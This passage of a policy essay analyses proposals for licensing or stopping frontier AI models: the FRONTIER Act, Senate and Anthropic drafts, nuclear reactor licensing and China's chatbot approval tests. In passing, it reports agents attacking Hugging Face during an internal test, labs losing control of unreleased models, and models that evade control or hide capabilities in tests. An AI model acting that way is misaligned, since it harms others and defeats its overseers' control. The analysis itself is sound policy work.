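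The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. In June, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

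Judging by the text of the June order, its review scheme would not settle another dispute like the one over Fable 5. The benchmark measures a model's hacking abilities and determines which models the review window covers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and the dispute was about whether the safeguards added to Fable were strong enough. An earlier review would not necessarily have helped either, because the US government had already taken part in testing those safeguards before the launch. Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that checks tied to a release will always be under commercial pressure to finish quickly. She would rather assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter.

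By the autumn the White House was relying on a lighter approach. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts June's plan for government scrutiny before release with the voluntary accord of 29 September, which Trump described as "self-policing". On 3 December officials and the signatories, including Anthropic, set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and that an independent committee of its board should review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These milestones do not require government approval for a release, but Lutnick's letter still allows the department to demand a licence from Anthropic again.

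## Bills that let the government stop a model, and who must prove what

Anthropic got its models back in June, but nobody settled how much evidence the Commerce Department had needed to take them away. Three drafts that circulated in Congress over the next four months tried to set a standard. Each would let the government stop a model instead of requiring a license. The drafts differ on how near the danger must be and who decides, and therefore on which side loses when the tests are inconclusive.

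### A licence for the auditors

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most complete of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors took the bill from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so the law would miss dangerous models that better algorithms had made possible to train with fewer operations.

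A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the organisations that audit developers, but developers would not need approval to release a model. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor and open its records and systems to it. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each.

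The lack of valid tests would affect the licensing of auditors before it affected any model. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of an applicant's plan, including its benchmarks and methods, is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet that standard. No applicant could honestly promise this today. If the Under Secretary applied the condition strictly and refused everyone, the largest developers would keep releasing models without a licensed auditor, because the duty to hire one starts a year after the first licence. If the Under Secretary applied it loosely, a licence would show little more than that the auditor was independent and had qualified staff.

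Auditors would also have a reason to report every weakness they could think of. They would lose their licence if models they had verified turned out to fall short, unless they had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored their advice. A developer that did not respond to the report could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill leaves later regulations to say when the developer must make the recommended changes.

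### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

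The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so "imminent" is a weaker condition than it sounds. Read literally, a risk that exists now meets the definition even if the attack is not close. A model on sale today with a material chance of helping a poisoner next year would qualify. A developer would certainly ask a court to give "imminent" its ordinary meaning instead.

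Under the bill, the Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is far less than proof that harm is likely. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer.

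A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time, based on current facts. The developer can go to the federal district court in Washington only after a final order, except to argue that the law is unconstitutional. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

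An understaffed department would therefore lose twice by doing nothing. Models would go on sale without an order, and existing orders would lapse.

The bill also requires a final order to include an assessment that uses any methods the Secretary has published that bear on the danger. If no such methods exist, the order doesn't need an assessment. This exception is sensible while the science is immature, but it gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods, since a published test that cleared a model would be evidence against an order.

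Orders could cover training and internal use as well as release. A power over releases alone could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add containment rules after that incident.

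Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. A secret letter like the one that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 would be unenforceable if it cited such a risk, though an official could try to avoid this limit by citing a different danger. The bill would also bar states from requiring approval before release on catastrophic-risk grounds, so California could not pass such a requirement.

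### The Senate's unwritten standard

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

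A duty of care, like the one in the final version of SB 1047, concerns what a developer does, while a power to block concerns what a model might do. If the government could block a model only after a breach of that duty, inconclusive evidence would favour the developer. If it could block any model it judged unsafe, even a careful developer might have to go to court to release its model.

The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

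### What Anthropic changed between June and October

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, shortly before the Commerce Department's order against the company. The framework proposed several ways to block unsafe models and left legislators to combine them. In one option, an agency could act if a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that its models posed a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards. The agency could also act if the developer had not published the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

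The framework also listed possible limits on the agency. One would require it to sue for any remedy, and another would let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and the bill would bar every other agency and official from doing so.

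Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. That is broadly true of the duties to test models, publish results and submit to independent evaluation, but the power to stop a model had become much narrower. The June framework would have let the agency act before a court ruled if the danger was imminent, whereas the October bill allowed a model to be blocked only if the danger was imminent. Missing reports and unqualified evaluators were no longer grounds for stopping a release, although an agency can prove these violations without testing the model. Anthropic had lost two products to a Commerce Department order in the meantime, which may help explain why it wanted a judge to decide, but the company's interest does not make that a bad idea.

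*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports criticism of the draft. Shakeel Hashim of *Transformer* called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and because it made models much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of the same problem in its June framework, and suggested rating evaluators and sometimes assigning them to developers at random.

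Bullock criticized the draft but also called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but that would not change who must prove what.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's October draft |
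|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The government judges the model unsafe | Foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale, from three listed causes |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | The government, subject to a court challenge | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evidence needed | A preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" | Not settled | Enough to persuade the judge |
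| Reach | Training, release and internal use | Release | Release or use |
| If nobody acts | The model stays on sale, and any order lapses | The model goes on sale | The model stays on sale |

### A model with a 5% chance of enabling a weapon

Suppose a company has released a model, and three evaluators have studied whether it could help someone make a biological weapon that would kill several hundred people. Two conclude that it could not. The third, using better prompts and tools, estimates a 15% chance that it will. Someone who trusted all three equally would average their estimates and get 5%. The FRONTIER Act makes such disagreements likely, because the Under Secretary can order a further assessment to check an earlier one.

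Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would probably win. The Secretary could suspend the model on a preliminary determination, and for up to 45 days no court could consider whether the evidence was good enough. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show only that adequate evidence supported the finding of a material risk, not that an attack was likely. One credible evaluator with a documented method might be enough. The developer could argue that 5% is not "material", which the bill does not define. It would find it harder to argue, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that rival models give the same help, because the bill excludes information only if the public can already get it from a source other than a foundation model.

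The same company's auditor might still have to pass the model, because the auditor compares expected benefits with expected harm. If the model is worth $200 billion when it is safe, as in the earlier examples, a 5% chance of an attack outweighs the benefits only if the attack would cause more than $3.8 trillion in harm. At $10 million per life, that is about 380,000 deaths. An auditor must refer a model to the Secretary only if it fails this comparison and also poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model because of a danger that the auditor had correctly judged acceptable.

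Under Anthropic's October draft, the developer would probably win. The model would stay on sale unless a judge ordered otherwise, and in a civil case the government usually has to persuade the judge that its account is probably true. The government would have to show only that the risk existed, not that an attack was more likely than not, but two of the three experts would testify that there was no risk. Even a judge who believed the third expert might not call the risk imminent if the weapon would take a year to build. If the weapon were chemical, the draft would not apply unless one of the other two causes was involved.

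Anthropic's June framework would have given the government a better chance, because the third evaluator's report could count as a finding of "significant risk" and nobody would have to show that the attack was close. But the framework does not specify which evaluation counts when several disagree.

It is unclear who would win a dispute under the Senate draft. The government would have the advantage if it could block a model it judged unsafe and leave the developer to sue. If the government first had to prove a breach of the duty of care, the developer could defend itself with the two reassuring evaluations.

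### Binding standards or strong evidence

ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, thought case-by-case powers were not enough. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, they asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They argued that AI companies had not been open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and could not be trusted to write their own rules.

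Under a stop power, the government has to build a case against each model it wants to stop, but a developer that violates a binding standard has broken the law even if no one has shown that its model is dangerous. Binding standards work well for things an inspector can check, such as how a company protects its weights. A standard that required developers to show that a model could not help make a weapon would in practice be a licensing requirement with the burden of proof on the developer. The letter does not say which kind of standard its signatories had in mind.

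The opposing view is that a government with poor tests should act rarely and only on strong evidence. Anthropic makes a mild version of this argument in its June framework, where it calls the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young" and says policymakers could start with a lighter approach, then revisit it as models advance and independent evaluators improve.

The earlier formula supports this view more than its critics might expect. Suppose strong evidence turns up against 20% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. The table compares a power to stop models only on such evidence with a gate that uses the weaker test from earlier, which refuses 50% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. As before, a catastrophe costs $10 trillion, a safe model brings $200 billion in benefits, and p is the chance that a model is dangerous.

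| Rule | Gain per model if p = 1% | If p = 2% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only on strong evidence | +$18 billion | +$38 billion | +$98 billion |
| Gate with the weaker test | −$29 billion | +$22 billion | +$174 billion |
| Refuse every model | −$98 billion | +$4 billion | +$310 billion |

The strict stop power is the best of the three when p is below about 2.4%, and refusing every model is best when p is above that. The gate with the weaker test is never best. If the tests are this poor, someone who rejects a ban should prefer a stop power to licensing.

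However, this depends on finding strong evidence against one in five dangerous models before they do any harm. That is plausible for break-ins, which models have already carried out. It is much less plausible for a pandemic, or for a model that hides what it can do, and the power to stop a model is useless without that evidence. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the laboratories have disclosed caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a disaster was foreseeable without an earlier one to point to.

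The government should also be able to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater. In the example, a 5% chance of several hundred deaths would not justify giving up a model worth $200 billion, so Anthropic's draft reaches the better result. If the same 5% applied to a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the FRONTIER Act would reach the better result. Yet each text applies a single standard of proof to every harm above its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

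### After the midterm elections

None of the three drafts had become law by December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act in the two months after its referral to committee, though the bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends on 3 January must be reintroduced in the next one.

The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The change on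 state laws addresses a common complaint. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

Losing Obernolte could make a bill harder to pass. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", could veto whatever passes. With 259 Democrats in the House, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes there and 11 in the Senate.

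Some support for a stop power comes from outside the Democratic Party. Lau and colleagues describe a new House caucus on AI safety with a Republican among its three chairs, and a business group, Leadership Now Project, that wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Rep. Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order AI systems shut down when they cause certain catastrophic incidents. An incident that has already happened would be the easiest trigger to prove, but the order would come too late to prevent the irreversible harms that worry supporters of licensing.

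Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November. Crowell & Moring reports that he wants federal safety standards verified by independent bodies, with fines for developers that violate them.

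## Approval before the science settled: reactors and Chinese AI services

The FRONTIER Act and its rivals would let a developer release a model unless somebody stopped it, partly because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is. Two governments have required approval first despite knowing similarly little about the risks. The United States licensed nuclear power reactors for almost two decades before anyone published a full estimate of the chance of a serious accident, and China has been approving public generative AI services since 2023. Critics predict that an authority without a validated test will decide arbitrarily, and there is enough of a record from both regimes to check this.

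### Distance, containment and the worst credible accident

In 1954 Congress empowered the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to license private reactors. A company needed one permit to build a plant and another to run it, and it had to supply the evidence of safety. Neither the AEC nor the companies could reliably estimate the probability of an accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, General Electric's engineers at the Hanford weapons site had tried, but they had too little operating experience and computing power. A 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, WASH-740, estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC relied on a poll of experts to estimate how likely such an accident was.

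The AEC therefore wrote its rules to limit the harm an accident could do. In 1950 its safety advisers had proposed a zone without residents around each reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, a common size among those ordered in the late 1960s, the radius is 17 miles. Utilities wanted plants nearer to their customers, and engineers offered a strong, nearly airtight containment building as a substitute for distance.

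The AEC wrote this trade into its siting rules in 1962. An applicant had to analyze a "maximum credible accident", which Mounfield describes as the industry's usual phrase for an extreme accident until Chernobyl. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post on a history of nuclear safety, explains that for water-cooled reactors, engineers assumed the largest pipe in the cooling system broke in half. They then assumed that a fixed share of the radioactive material, including half of the iodine, escaped into the containment, and that the containment leaked at its design rate. A person standing at the plant's boundary for two hours could receive no more than 25 rem, a dose too small to cause immediate illness. *The Commercial Demand is Born* notes that the rules set no maximum leak rate. A company could buy less land if it built a tighter containment or added safety equipment.

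Applicants also had to show that the plant would survive each of a list of other accidents, called design-basis accidents, even if an important component failed at the same time. Several barriers separated the fuel from the public, from the metal cladding around the fuel to the containment and the empty land outside. Engineers made each barrier stronger than their calculations required because they did not fully trust the calculations.

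None of this required anyone to know how often pipes break, but somebody had to judge which accidents were credible. The AEC's decisions on hard cases suggest that this judgement was not random. In 1964 its staff opposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault, because the design relied on letting the reactor building shift during an earthquake, which nobody had tested. The company could understand that objection and, in principle, answer it with an experiment, but it abandoned the site. The AEC's advisory committee had looked at the same evidence and concluded that the plant could be safe.

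### A cooling system that nobody had tested at full scale

Reactors quickly grew larger, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core could sometimes breach the containment. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which pumps in water after a pipe breaks to keep the core from melting. Engineers had very little experimental evidence that it would work.

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model, and most of the water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too crude to show what would happen in a real plant. A history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, traces the controversy to the same doubts raised earlier by the design of a larger Idaho test reactor, the Loss of Fluid Test (LOFT).

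The AEC kept issuing licences but tightened its rules. It published interim criteria in June 1971 and held public hearings from January 1972 until the summer of 1973. At the hearings, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that nobody could trust the companies' calculations, and some of the AEC's own researchers expressed doubts when questioned. The final rules lowered the temperature limit for fuel cladding from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. They also required pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard figure.

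The first LOFT tests with nuclear fuel took place in late 1978. The fuel stayed much cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted, and in 1988 the NRC began to accept more realistic calculations. The AEC's margins had therefore been large enough for the accident it had planned for, though it did not know this when it licensed dozens of reactors.

### What the older criteria had missed

In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study of accident probabilities, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team studied two plants. For each initial fault, such as a leak, they drew a tree of what could go right or wrong afterwards, and combined measured failure rates for pumps and valves with estimates for human mistakes. One appendix covers common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables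 several systems that engineers had counted as independent.

The team estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and concluded that most meltdowns would kill few or no members of the public. It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed significantly to the risk. The AEC had concentrated on a break in the largest pipe, reasoning that a plant able to survive the worst break could survive a smaller one. But during a small leak the reactor can stay at high pressure, so the plant needs different pumps, and the operators have time to misread what is happening and intervene wrongly.

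The study's numbers proved hard to use. According to an NRC account, the study's executive summary presented very low probabilities so confidently that it hid their uncertainty. In 1977 the NRC set up a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The NRC then told its staff to use the method cautiously, which discouraged them from using it at all.

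About two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, and according to the NRC history, it restored the study's reputation.

Three Mile Island is also the best evidence for the older approach. The AEC had required the containment building in case of a large pipe break, but the building also held in an accident its designers had not planned for, and very little radioactive material reached the public.

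The accident gave less support to the study's figures. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so at the estimated 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 2.5%. Either the country had been unlucky or the estimate was too low for plants like Three Mile Island, whose reactors came from a different manufacturer than those at the two plants studied.

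In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also shut off the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Engineers at the manufacturer saw the danger, but nobody gave Three Mile Island's operators clear new instructions. Approving each plant in advance did not help the regulator or the industry learn from this incident.

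### What the reactor gate cost

Critics allege that regulation made nuclear power unaffordable and kept the country burning coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that the construction cost per kilowatt, excluding interest, roughly tripled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island. New safety rules sometimes came when a plant was half built and forced builders to redo work.

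Measuring how much of the increase the rules caused is much harder. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision, and treats safety requirements as one cause among several. Utilities ordered a record 41 reactors in 1973 despite the licensing system. They later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, but in those years growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply and borrowing had become expensive.

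Other critics thought the AEC too lenient, because Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974. The record supports both complaints to some degree, but neither is about arbitrary decisions. The AEC approved nearly everything that met its criteria, and its main mistake was to leave likely accidents out of those criteria.

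### How China approves a chatbot

Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to assess the service's safety and file it with the government (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026). Chinese law calls this a filing, but officials test the service themselves and can withhold the filing number, so in practice it works as a licensing requirement.

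The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 approved services as of 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications needed only to register with a local office because they run on a model that has already been through the process. ABC Color points out that neither figure counts models or companies. The total number of approved services was 988 at the end of June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so the regulator approved about two a day over the next four months. The notice does not report refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate the refusal rate.

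The technical criteria are unusually specific. TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, set them out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says this document sets a clear standard for the assessment in the 2023 rules. The document's successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps its pass marks.

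| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
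| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion and harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights. The last two are inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. A model must also answer questions on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse every political question.

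The 2024 document lets a company assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legality must sign the report. Failing a requirement need not end the application, because the company can explain the failure and describe how it plans to fix it. The company must produce the evidence, but the document does not specify what officials must do with a report that only partly meets the requirements.

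### A precise test of the wrong danger

The 90% test is a good measurement. If the questions are independent, a model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time will pass about 3% of the time, and one that gives them 92% of the time will fail about 1% of the time. The government has banned certain content, and a banned answer is itself the harm, so the authority does not need to estimate how much harm follows from a score. Officials can still argue about what damages the national image, but they are judging actual answers.

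The pass mark, however, applies to all 31 risks combined. A bank of 2,000 questions needs to include only 20 on some risks, including danger to a person's physical or mental health. A model that answered all 20 badly would lose about one percentage point and could easily pass. The 2025 standard also suggests training a model on questions that provoke risky answers and then retesting it, but does not require the training questions to differ from the assessment questions. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

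Neither document includes a test for the dangers that worry supporters of licensing elsewhere. The 2024 text tells companies to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits this clause. The regime covers only services for the public, so a company can use an unassessed model internally. Because a filing applies to a service, it does not stop someone who has downloaded a model's weights from retraining it.

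Chinese officials know about some of these gaps. By September 2026, the regulator had approved more than 1,100 services. That month, Wang Zhiwei of the cyberspace administration's data and technology centre said there was still an urgent need for routine professional testing of safety guardrails and checks for hidden backdoors and contaminated training data (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published the same month, warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that its progress may escape human control.

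China's newer rules on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) come closer to addressing this problem. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that a May 2026 policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety.

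Some Chinese researchers want to go further. Zeng Yi of Renmin University co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They and their colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. They found that only about a fifth of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. The recommendations are not any government's position, and they leave open how to validate the tests.

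### Where the comparisons with frontier models break down

Supporters of licensing can cite reactors as a case in which requiring approval protected people before anyone could calculate the risk. But the AEC had an advantage that an AI authority lacks. It knew how much radioactive material a core contained, so it could put an upper limit on what might escape without knowing how likely an escape was. An AI evaluator can't set a similar limit because of the elicitation gap, meaning that tests may not reveal everything a model can do.

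The AEC also knew which assumptions were pessimistic. Extra decay heat always makes a reactor harder to cool, so assuming 20% more could only make the calculation more cautious. An evaluator adding a margin to an AI test score does not always know which way to adjust it, because models may behave better or worse in a test than in real use.

Finally, most of the harm from a reactor accident falls near the reactor, while a model on the internet can harm people anywhere. A company that hosts its model can put barriers around it, such as protection against theft and a tested way to shut it down, which might partly serve the purpose of a containment building but are no use once the weights are public. A reactor also runs for decades, long enough for regulators to find out which of their assumptions were wrong, while a developer may replace a frontier model within months.

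The Chinese comparison fails for a different reason. A bad answer from a chatbot is usually a small harm that officials can see and correct, so a rule that allows 10% of answers to be bad makes sense. The same tolerance would be useless for preventing a model from helping someone build a weapon. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for dangerous help, which meets the Chinese pass mark for refusals. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

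A dangerous model might even pass more easily than a harmless one, since a more capable model is probably better at working out which questions it should refuse. The Chinese assessment is therefore uninformative at best about catastrophic risk, and by the earlier arithmetic, either a ban or no rule always does at least as well as licensing based on such a test. This result doesn't apply to the AEC's criteria, because a containment building reduces the harm from a bad reactor even when the regulator has mistaken it for a good one.

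## Licensing criteria that need no validated capability test

An AI authority with no reliable test of whether a model is dangerous could look for safeguards that limit the harm if it is, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. It could ask whether a developer secures its models, monitors them and can shut them down, since an inspector can check all three.

### Compute thresholds

Most of the bills so far use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover. An inspector can check whether a model exceeds it using training records and data-centre invoices. A threshold makes no model safer by itself, and an authority that denied a licence to every model above it would be imposing a ban. The threshold should determine which developers must meet other conditions.

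According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a compute threshold works only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are harmless. Developers may one day spread a dangerous training run over many small, unmonitored clusters. Governments could respond by limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, or by having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, but these measures are increasingly intrusive.

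A developer can also gain capability without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and giving it more computing time for each answer. None of the regimes it compares imposes duties based on the computing used for answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

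Legislators can at least keep the threshold current. The House version of the Sanders-Casar bill starts at 10^25 operations and has the new department's secretary adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But legislators must also decide which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on its main training run, 2 × 10^25 on generating artificial training data and 2 × 10^25 on a run that failed. The model is above a threshold of 10^26 if the law counts everything, and below it if the law leaves out either of the smaller items.

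### Licensing the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose to avoid these problems by regulating the companies that build frontier models. Their main example of these problems is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold.

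They also argue that many of the risks come from the company as a whole. A developer might let a rival steal a powerful training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Two of its models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a capable agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Rules for individual models would miss these risks, and they would also force regulators to decide when a retrained model counts as a new one. A company could instead report regularly on everything it is training, storing and using, however it divides its work into models.

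Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. An authority could check this from company accounts, though it may not be able to obtain a foreign developer's. A developer could try to split its spending among several companies, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Evasion would also be easy to notice, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

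The more serious objection, which they raise themselves, is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend much less. They concede they have no very good answer. They would still regulate the leaders, whose newest systems may pose risks that cheaper ones do not, and they favour large investments to make infrastructure more resilient.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper is about who regulation should cover, and it does not propose licensing. It mentions requirements ranging from disclosure to the operating licences, constant inspections and staff clearances of nuclear power, without endorsing any particular set. A licence would fit their structure quite well, because an authority would make perhaps ten decisions a year and a company's licence could cover models it uses only internally.

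However, a company's size is only a reason to watch it, so the authority would still need other criteria for refusing a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation mainly so that governments can learn about the risks, and a duty to report would serve that purpose without a licence. Refusing to license a company is also more drastic than refusing to license a model. If a refusal meant switching off products that hundreds of millions of people use, an authority would rarely dare to issue one, and the company would know that. To be workable, a licence would need separate parts, so that the authority could stop a company from starting new training runs while leaving its existing products on sale.

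### Guarding the weights and the test environment

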